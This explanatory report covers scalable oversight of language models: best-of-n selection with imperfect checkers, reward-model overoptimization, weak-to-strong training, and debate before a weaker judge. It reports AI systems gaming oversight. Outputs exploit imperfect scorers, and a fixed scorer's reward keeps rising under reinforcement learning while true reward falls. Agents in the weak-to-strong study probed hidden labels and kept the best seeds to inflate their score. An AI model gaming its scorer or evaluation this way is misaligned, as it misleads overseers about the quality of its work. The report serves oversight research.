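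A better scorer would have had sound solutions to choose from. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's solutions that reached the right answer on easier word problems, and the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them.

Newer models, too, sometimes produce a right answer that isn't their most common one. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks. At least one answer was right on 91.9% of the questions, but the most common answer was right on only 72.2%.

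### The limit set by false acceptances

Suppose the overseer accepts or rejects each output, and the operator picks one of the accepted outputs at random. If 1% of outputs are right, and the overseer accepts all the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones, then out of 10,000 outputs it accepts 100 right ones and 198 wrong ones, so an accepted output is right 34% of the time. Drawing a million outputs multiplies both counts by 100 and leaves the percentage unchanged. If the overseer instead accepts 20% of the wrong outputs, it accepts 1,980 wrong ones for every 100 right ones, and an accepted output is right 5% of the time.

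In general, if a share p of outputs is right and the overseer accepts a share t of the right ones and f of the wrong ones, the limit is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Iyengar proves that n draws reach this limit multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s is the share of all outputs that the overseer accepts. In the example, the chances of ending up with a right output are:

| Outputs drawn | Perfect overseer | 2% false acceptance | 20% false acceptance |
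|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 33.6% | 4.8% |

With ten draws, the overseer with a 2% false acceptance rate does almost as well as a perfect one, so a small trial would not reveal the limit.

For 90% of accepted outputs to be right, the false acceptance rate in this example would have to be about 0.11%. When right outputs are rare, the false acceptance rate has to be about a ninth of the fraction of outputs that are right. The overseer therefore has to be strictest on the hard tasks where drawing more outputs adds most to coverage.

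If the overseer scores the outputs and the operator takes the one with the highest score, the limit is instead the share of correct outputs among those with the very highest scores. That share may be higher or lower than the share among all acceptable outputs.

### When more attempts do harm

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much an imperfect checker limits best-of-n on programming tasks. They used the short test suites of the HumanEval benchmark as the checker and much longer hidden test suites to determine which programs were correct. Many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs that passed the short tests were wrong.

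This is compatible with the earlier finding by Zhou and colleagues that strong models' errors are harder to catch, because strong models also make fewer errors. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and the tests pass 5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and the tests pass 15% of its wrong programs. About 17% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 4% of the strong model's, even though a wrong program from the strong model is three times as likely to pass. Iyengar found that false acceptance rates rose with the generator's ability on three programming benchmarks.

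Extra attempts can make matters worse if accepting a wrong output has a cost. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama gets them right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The checker accepts every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones, and the operator stops at the first program that passes. Working through these figures gives:

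| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Chance that a program accepted on this attempt is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

Most easy tasks end at the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones. A program accepted on the third attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the operator should give up after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the operator should give up after one. In the real data, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested. When the harm was large enough, the best number was zero.

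### Scores on a continuous scale

Suppose instead that the quality of outputs and their scores are both normally distributed, with correlation ρ. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, the quality G of an output with score P is

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

where Z is random, independent of the score, and zero on average. Choosing the output with the highest score doesn't favour high or low values of Z, so its average in the chosen output is also zero. The expected gain in quality over a single random output is therefore

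ρ × (expected maximum of n draws)

as Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove. The expected maximum is about 1.5 standard deviations for ten draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. A scorer with a correlation of 0.5 achieves half of each. To match what a perfect scorer gets from ten draws, it needs nearly 600. Each additional draw helps less than the one before, but as long as ρ is positive, none of them hurts.

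This changes if the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. *Heavy-tailed* quantities take extreme values much more often than normally distributed ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines a quantity as heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually only one of them is extreme. A score is the sum of an output's quality and the scorer's error. If the errors have a much heavier tail than the quality, the highest of many scores will usually belong to an output with a huge error and ordinary quality.

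For example, suppose a scorer measures quality perfectly, except that it adds a random bonus of 10 to 100 standard deviations to one output in 1,000. The correlation between score and quality is still about 0.46, so the formula for normal distributions predicts that choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 outputs improves quality by about 1.8 standard deviations. The actual gain is about 2.3 with 100 outputs, because usually none of them has a bonus, and 1.2 with 1,000. With 10,000 it is close to zero, because at least one output almost certainly has a bonus and is chosen for it.

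Scores out of ten are bounded, so they can't be heavy-tailed, but the gain from choosing the highest-scoring output disappears in the same way if most of the outputs with full marks are bad.

Reddy and Karmakar tested the normal formula on a task of writing short programs. When choosing from 4,096 candidates, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 picked programs that earned only 32% as much true reward as a perfect scorer's picks. So a correlation measured over ordinary outputs can be a poor guide to how well a scorer does at the top of its range.

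### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens as n grows. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They then used the smaller models to choose among a language model's answers. As n increased, the chosen answers' true reward rose and later fell, while the smaller model's own scores for them kept rising. The true reward followed the formula

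true reward = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The true reward is relative to the average without selection. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the distribution of ordinary ones. With natural logarithms, it is 0 for n = 1, 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It depends only on n, because taking the top-ranked of n answers shifts the distribution by the same amount whatever the ranking is based on. (If answers repeat or tie, the formula gives an upper bound.)

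The coefficient α is the true reward gained per unit of d at the start. The coefficient β determines how quickly that gain shrinks as selection favours answers that the scorer rates too highly. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the true reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, or about 147 draws. It falls to 0.66 at 60,000 draws, and the whole gain is lost at about 24 million.

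Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They suggest that random noise in the scores slows the initial gain, while the later fall comes mostly from answers unlike those in the scorer's training data. One question in their study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a small scorer gave its highest score to "A sponge". Among 100, it gave its highest score to an answer about a tornado, which scored much higher than "A sponge" but had a lower true reward. Not every question followed the average trend, and on this one the true reward later recovered.

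Larger scorers were harder to exploit, and β fell smoothly as they grew. A larger generator gained less from selection than a smaller one, but the gap between score and true reward was almost the same for both. Each scorer read an answer once and produced a number, so the study doesn't show how β would change if the same scorer had more inference compute.

Reinforcement learning against the same scorers also produced a rise and fall, but it followed the formula d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

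The quality of the chosen output does not always fall at the values of n that people use. In Reddy and Karmakar's smallest programming domain, the quality of a weak scorer's choices peaked at about 512 candidates and then collapsed. In a domain with about ten billion possible programs, a weak scorer's results levelled off, while a strong scorer's kept improving up to 4,096 candidates. At that point, though, the strong scorer's choices were only 59% as good as a perfect scorer's, down from 94% with few candidates.

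### Exploiting an overseer by accident

Best-of-n selection can optimize against the overseer even when the generator isn't trying to deceive it. Reddy and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 32 to 48 programs per coding problem, then score them without running them. On one benchmark, Haiku's choices were 83.5% as good as those made by running the real tests when there were two candidates, but only 72.9% as good when there were 32. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, the figure fell from 85.5% to 82.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

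On 13% of the problems where the candidates differed in quality, at least one of 32 ordinary programs got 0.8 or more from the judge, Haiku, but 0.2 or less on the tests. A model asked to write subtly wrong code that would fool the judge wrote mostly correct code. Choosing among honest attempts produced far larger errors than deliberate deception did, though a more capable model might be better at deceiving.

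Training can optimize against an imperfect scorer more strongly than best-of-n selection does. In one of their reinforcement learning experiments, the reward from a fixed scorer kept rising while the reward from running the programs fell by 90%. When the scorer was regularly refitted to a small stream of real test results, the reward from running the programs stayed six times as high as with the fixed scorer.

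Careful checking may help most on the outputs the scorer chose. In the larger simulated domain, 300 corrections on those outputs improved the scorer more than 3,000 on random ones. The advantage disappeared on real code with a very weak scorer, because its choices were too uninformative. An operator with a reasonably good low-budget overseer could therefore rerun it at full budget on its top choices, though this would not reveal mistakes the overseer makes at every budget.

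### Combining weak checkers

A lower false acceptance rate raises the limit, and combining different checkers is one way to get it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver from 33 reward models and language-model judges. Each checker votes on whether an answer is right. Weaver estimates the checkers' accuracy mainly from how often they agree with one another, gives the more accurate ones more weight, and picks the answer most likely to be right. It needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions. For the 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, the average results were:

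| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Llama checks its own answers | 66.9% |
| Simple average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about four-fifths of the gap between taking the first answer and selecting perfectly. This took a lot of checking, but a small model trained to imitate Weaver's scores on a given task kept about 98% of its performance and used 99.97% less compute for checking. This is strong evidence that a checker using little compute can select well, at least on the kind of task it was trained on.

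Weaver's estimates assume that checkers make mistakes independently of one another, both on right answers and on wrong ones. If several checkers make the same mistake, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. Adding checkers helped less as their number grew, which the researchers attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

Taking a majority vote among judges can even lower the limit, if the vote increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. Iyengar found that this happened with real judges on a set of 500 MATH problems but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On the MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

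### Spending the budget on answers or checks

Checking also uses compute that could produce more answers. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of checker at equal total compute. A *discriminative* checker reads a solution once and outputs a score, while a *generative* one writes out its reasoning first. The discriminative checker had 1.5 billion parameters, and the model producing the solutions had 32 billion. Scoring 32 solutions with the discriminative checker took about 2% as much compute as generating them. One round of generative checking took over 50% more compute than generating the solutions.

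On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, a single answer was right 51.9% of the time. With 32 answers, the cheap checker's top choice was right 60.8% of the time, and the most common answer 66.6%. Combining the two gave 69.1%. The combined method averages the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, then subtracts

0.5 · ln N / (m + 1)

where N is the number of solutions and m is how many reached that answer. With 32 solutions, an answer that appears once loses 0.87, and one that appears ten times loses 0.16. This protects against a single wrong solution with a freakishly high score. It works only where outputs have short final answers to compare, which most essays and programs do not.

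When both methods had the same time limit, this method beat generative checking by 15.3 percentage points in one comparison, mainly because it left more time for generating solutions. Generative checking did better once the total budget exceeded roughly what was needed to generate 35 solutions. By then, more solutions added little coverage, so it was more useful to improve selection.

### When the scorer and generator share weights

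The checkers in Weaver were mostly different models from the generator, and the low-compute checker in the AIME experiment also had its own weights. A low-compute overseer that shares the generator's weights doesn't have that advantage. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. Much as Song and colleagues did, they measured a checker's benefit by how much the share of correct answers rose when they kept only the answers it accepted. That increase is the most that unlimited resampling with the checker could add.

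Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. The gain was smaller when the solver's and checker's answers were more similar. Better solvers also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, but a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from models in other families.

Shared mistakes would explain this, but so would models having already checked their own solutions. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The model has already missed any error that survives such a check, so fewer errors remain that it could catch on a second look. The same would apply to a high-budget run that checks its work as it goes.

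*Verification Mirage* (2026) examined models checking their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds that a model misjudged its answer were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right. A checker that was lenient toward every model's answers would show a similar pattern, so this figure alone doesn't establish that shared weights are the cause.

Shared misconceptions also limit how much extra compute for checking can help. Suppose again that 1% of outputs are right, and that a tenth of the wrong ones rest on a misconception the overseer shares, so it always accepts them. If it also accepts 1% of the other wrong outputs, an accepted output is right 8.5% of the time. Giving the overseer enough compute to reject all the other wrong outputs raises this only to 9.2%. A checker that rejected half of the outputs based on misconceptions, but still accepted 1% of the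 other wrong ones, would raise it to about 15%.

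## Training a strong model on weak labels

An operator can use an overseer's verdicts as training data instead of using them to pick outputs. The overseer labels thousands of examples, some wrongly, and a stronger model trains on the labels. When the stronger model ends up more accurate than the overseer, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

### The original experiment

This line of research began at OpenAI with Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For each task, they did three things:

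1. They trained a small model on true labels, then had it label examples it had not seen. This was the supervisor.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy was the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is then

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that does as well as it would have with true labels has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

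The models came from the GPT-4 family and shared an architecture and pretraining data, but the largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The supervisors lacked knowledge that the students had.

A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student. In a side experiment, the image classifier AlexNet, which was right 56.6% of the time, labelled images for two newer models. The first reached 60.7% accuracy against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the second reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The second student was more accurate but had a lower PGR, 0.42 compared with 0.58.

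### Language tasks, chess puzzles and reward models

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different margins:

| Task | PGR from ordinary training | Effect of a wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, turned into two-way choices | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose with the size of the student |
| Chess puzzles, where the model names the best first move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 at some small gaps | PGR fell |
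| Reward modelling, where the model predicts which ChatGPT answer people preferred | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

The chess result is more worrying for oversight with little inference compute. Many language benchmarks test knowledge and concepts that a large model already has, so a few rough labels may be enough to show it what the task is. Chess puzzles also require calculation, and an overseer with little inference compute can't do much of it.

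Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by adding two supervisors of intermediate size. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the final student, whereas it had levelled off with direct training. The same method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. An operator could try it with inference budgets, using a 500-token run to label data for a 5,000-token run, which would then label data for a 50,000-token run, but the chess experiment varied the models rather than their inference budgets.

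On language tasks, a *confidence loss* worked much better. This extra term in the training objective rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. When the student was small, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The method assumes that the student is usually right when it is confident, so it would also strengthen any misconception the student held confidently.

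For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the preference labels. This raised the PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2, probably because it made the relevant concepts more prominent in the model.

### Random errors and learnable errors

A student trained on partly wrong labels can be more accurate than the labels because some errors are hard to learn. Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 300 wrong. If the errors fall at random, no rule predicts them, and the rule that matches the labels best is the correct one. A student that learns this rule agrees with 70% of the labels but answers every question correctly. If instead the supervisor is wrong on the 300 longest questions, a student can match all the labels by answering short questions correctly and long ones wrongly, which gives it the same 70% accuracy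 as the supervisor.

A student that already has the right concept tends to learn the correct rule first and the exceptions later. In reward modelling with a wide gap between supervisor and student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 0.05 to the PGR in reward modelling and about 0.15 on language tasks, but finding that point requires true labels.

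Burns and colleagues also made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of errors. Students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training. When the errors were on the longest examples, students began to imitate the errors much sooner. An overseer with little inference compute seems likely to make errors on long examples too, because it has less compute for each step of a long proof or program.

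In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although the larger ones had more capacity to copy them. Apparently a large pretrained model has difficulty reproducing the particular mistakes of a much smaller one. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their results too optimistic, because future models may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say.

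Oh, Song and Yun (2025) proved in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that such correction can happen in a simple neural network. Each example in their artificial data contains easy clues to its label, hard clues or both. The weak model can use only the easy clues, so it guesses on examples that have only hard ones. But it correctly labels most examples that have both, and the strong model learns from these what the hard clues mean. With enough data, the strong model gets almost every new example right while still disagreeing with some of its training labels. When Oh and colleagues kept training it until it matched every label, its error rate returned almost to the weak model's.

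Something similar could happen in oversight. An overseer may reject a proof because of an obvious arithmetic slip and never notice that the proof also skips a case. If skipped cases and obvious slips often occur together, a student could learn from these rejections that skipped cases are bad.

### What the student's disagreement guarantees

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a condition under which the student must improve on its supervisor. They measure the distance between two functions as the average squared difference between their outputs. After training,

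distance(student, truth) ≤ distance(supervisor, truth) − distance(student, supervisor)

The left side is the student's error, and the first term on the right is the supervisor's error. The last term, called the misfit, is how far the trained student still disagrees with the supervisor's labels. The student's error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

The theorem has four conditions:

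- The task is to predict a number, with squared error as the loss.
- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in it. This holds when training changes only the last linear layer of a network.
- The true function is in that set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor, over all possible data.

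In the geometric proof, the student's possible functions form a convex region that contains the truth but may not contain the supervisor. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. If the lines from that point to the truth and to the supervisor formed an acute angle, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor, so that point would not be the nearest. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

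Suppose the supervisor has a squared error of 5, of which 1 comes from an error the student can also learn and 4 from an unrelated error the student can't represent. The trained student learns only the first error. Its error is 1 and its disagreement with the supervisor is 4, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. A student that could represent both errors would copy both, so its disagreement would be 0 and its error 5.

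Disagreement alone doesn't show that a student is good, since a student that ignored its training and answered at random would also disagree with its supervisor a great deal. The theorem's conditions rule this out, but real training meets them only roughly. Charikar and colleagues give a second version of the theorem for a limited number of labels and for students that can only approximate the truth. It adds error terms, some of which shrink so slowly that halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

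*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification, where a model gives a probability for each answer. The gain is again at least as large as the disagreement, now measured by KL divergence. But the training method swaps the student and supervisor in the divergence formula that ordinary training uses. The student is also an average of many simple classifiers on top of a fixed network (100 in some experiments). The guarantee does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of all of a language model's weights.

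When the student can't represent the truth exactly, it may end up worse than its supervisor. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that for one common class of linear students,

student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

They describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest error. The most accurate supervisor may therefore not produce the most accurate student.

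Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data can't always show whether training on a supervisor's labels will help. They give two cases with the same data and the same supervisors' answers, but a student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error 3 lower than that supervisor's in one case and 1 higher in the other. Only true labels can distinguish the two cases, though a small number is often enough.

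### When the supervisor has the student's own weights

None of these experiments trained a model's high-budget runs on labels from its own low-budget runs. The first difficulty with doing this is that PGR becomes misleading. Suppose that before any training, the overseer's verdicts are right 60% of the time and the high-budget run's are right 75% of the time. Training on the overseer's labels lowers the high-budget run to 70%, whereas training on true labels would have raised it to 80%. The PGR is 0.5, even though training on the overseer's labels made the high-budget run less accurate. Burns and colleagues' largest students were already near this situation, since on many language tasks they did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on true labels. An experiment with two budgets therefore also has to report the high-budget run's accuracy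 before training.

The second difficulty is that the student may learn to imitate the overseer's errors. At first, the high-budget run will disagree with many of the overseer's labels because it is the better judge. But Charikar and colleagues' theorem concerns the disagreement that remains after training, and training pushes the student to remove it. Because the student has the overseer's weights, it could reproduce the labels by learning to think briefly or by working out what a hasty judgement would be. If it matched them perfectly, its disagreement would be 0 and so would its gain. Iterated amplification avoids this problem because its labels come from more compute than the student uses.

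In an experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues came closest to testing a supervisor and student that share weights. They trained both as simple classifiers on the internal features that a single model computes for each question. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly. The student improved little on the supervisor and copied many of its errors. When they instead trained the student on true labels, randomly corrupted to match the supervisor's accuracy, it was far more accurate than those labels.

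In another experiment, they made the supervisor's answer trivial to copy by adding it to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. Consistent with this, Goel and colleagues found that students tend to gain less from supervisors similar to themselves.

A low-budget overseer may often be wrong only because it ran out of thinking time, which is a reason for optimism. If it misses an error on one attempt and finds it on the next, its misses are partly random, and training averages out random errors. Burns and colleagues also tested a mixture of random and consistent errors. They took labels from a supervisor that used 300 of the features, then flipped some at random. The student almost recovered the original supervisor's accuracy but did not exceed it. By analogy,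 training on a low-budget overseer's labels would remove its random errors and leave its consistent ones.

A low-budget overseer's errors seem to be more random when it has an official answer to check against. With one, Lin's low-effort exam graders were mainly noisier than the high-effort ones, so training on their grades might work well, but they became too generous without it. Voting barely helped Pandit and colleagues' low-effort judges of proofs, which suggests that many of their misses were not random. Training on such verdicts would probably teach the student to accept the same kinds of bad steps.

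The overseer could make the same error each time it answers a particular question, while its errors across different questions still look random. A student with different weights might then find no pattern to learn. A student with the same weights can learn the errors more easily, because it can directly compute the overseer's probable answer to each question.

A student can still outperform a teacher of equal ability. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a teacher and a student that fit the same kind of linear model by the same method. The teacher learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns only from m examples that the teacher has labelled. The student beats the teacher when m is in a middle range. It then learns only part of what the teacher learned, and that part may contain more of the teacher's signal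 than of its noise. With fewer examples, the student misses too much of the signal, and with more, it learns the noise as well.

The useful range of label counts depends on the noise and on how the data vary. It can split in two, so there is no simple rule for how many labels to use. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite experiments on language models in which additional teacher labels also eventually eliminated the student's gain. Their student starts from scratch, while a high-budget run starts with the weights that produced the labels, so the high-budget run may need far fewer examples before it copies the overseer.

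An operator could also train only on cases that the overseer can judge reliably, and hope that the student handles harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles and true labels. Training on puzzles that people find easy improved the models on somewhat harder puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, the models did no better than without training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

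### Labels for unfamiliar data

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label pictures degraded in 19 ways. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19.

Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains on the examples that all the supervisors label alike. It then trains on all the examples, while the method adjusts how much weight each supervisor's labels get. Although the method had no true labels, it usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor. They report improvements of 33% to 57% over the best alternative, depending on the type of task.

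RAVEN works because supervisors that do equally well on familiar data can differ widely on unfamiliar data. Even supervisors that differed only in the random starting point of their training varied enough for this. Repeated runs of a single overseer with little inference compute share all their weights and would probably vary less. If every run shared a misconception about an example, RAVEN would treat that example as easy and use it to start the student's training.

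### Weak models as critics

A weak model may be able to give useful advice on work it can't judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The comment can be as general as a reminder to check a boundary case.

Qwen3-8B solved 43 of 60 competition mathematics problems on its first attempt, and 45 after criticism from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 24 on its own. A difference of two problems could easily be due to chance. Criticism from Phi-4-mini, a smaller version of Phi-4, raised Phi-4's accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0% on hard science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions.

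Some of these gains probably came from the second attempt itself, and the comparison can't isolate that effect because it did not include a strong model that revised its answer without criticism. To test bad advice, Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had led the strong model to change a right answer to a wrong one. On the science questions, the strong model had at least one right answer in four attempts 68.2% of the time with these critiques, 74.8% with no criticism and 77.3% with ordinary critiques. On the instruction-following test, the strong model did much better even with the bad critiques than the model that answered only once, so having another try seems to have helped a lot there.

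Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would have after a good critique, without needing to see one. Accuracy in following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Accuracy on science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% during training, but fell to 39.3% by the end. The method keeps the weak critic's critique only if the revised answer matches an answer key, so the strong model's training relied on true labels as well as weak supervision.

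An advantage of criticism for a low-budget overseer is that the high-budget run can reject a bad suggestion after thinking about it at length. But because the run can reject suggestions, criticism provides little protection if it has reason to ignore good ones.

Other recent methods also avoid having the strong model copy the weak model's answers. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes the difference between a better and a worse weak model and applies the same change to the strong one. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), the strong model learns from a program that checks its answers, and a weak teacher affects only how much each update counts. The strong models learned faster, but the program still determined which answers were right, so this method speeds up training more than it lets the weak model oversee the strong one.

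### Methods found by AI agents

The highest recent PGR comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on improving weak-to-strong training. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a Qwen model with 4 billion in predicting which of two chat answers people preferred. Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and about $18,000 of compute.

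The 0.97 is hard to interpret because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed the prediction for a single example and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, says that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task. They also tried the best method on other tasks, and it reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

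One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relied only partly on the weak labels. Without using labels, it searched the strong model's internal activations for a direction that consistently separated good answers from bad ones. It then used the weak labels to determine which end of the direction was "good" and to help choose training examples. After training the strong model on those examples, the method adjusted it further by rewarding confident verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

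Methods like this one might work when the overseer is the same model with less inference compute, because the knowledge they draw out is already in the weights and the overseer only has to point to it. But they find whatever the model consistently treats as true, which can include misconceptions, and an overseer with the same weights would not contradict those.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates which weak labels are wrong by comparing them with the strong model's own preferences. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the result by only half a point, which could be chance. The researchers attribute this to how they measured Sonnet 4's preferences. They had it choose between two answers with a single token, which they say gave too weak a signal to correct the labels.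 They have not yet tried letting it reason before it chooses.

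## Debate before a judge with less compute

A low-budget overseer may miss a flaw that it could recognise if someone pointed it out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second strong AI system point out such flaws. Two debaters argue before a weaker judge, and each gains by exposing the other's errors. With one model at two budgets, both debaters would run on the high budget and the judge on the low one.

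### How a debate works

Call the debaters Alice and Bob. A debate has four steps:

1. Alice and Bob see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. The winner receives a reward, and the loser an equal penalty.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge never needs a full list of the merits of both places, because the debate follows a single line of argument.

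Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training. They hope a model rewarded for winning debates will learn to give true answers, which the operator can then use without holding a debate each time. This depends on their central claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits, with a judge that could see only six pixels. Debates over which pixels to reveal raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

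### What a quick judge can settle

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Suppose the judge can make only quick checks, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one adviser supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can settle questions in the class NP, which includes puzzles like sudoku. If two debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains NP and is thought to be much larger.

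The extra power comes from the alternating turns. With one adviser, the answer is yes if there is some evidence x that convinces the judge H. With a debate, it is yes if

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(question, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

Here x₀ is Alice's first statement, x₁ is Bob's reply, and so on.

For example, there are 82,025 prime numbers below 1,048,576 (2 to the power 20). Suppose Alice says there are 82,026. She must then give a count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to the false total, at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice splits that half again, and after 20 splits a single number remains. The judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one test, instead of testing a million numbers.

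Bob needs to know the correct counts to name the wrong half each time. The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' compute. It assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge's checks are right.

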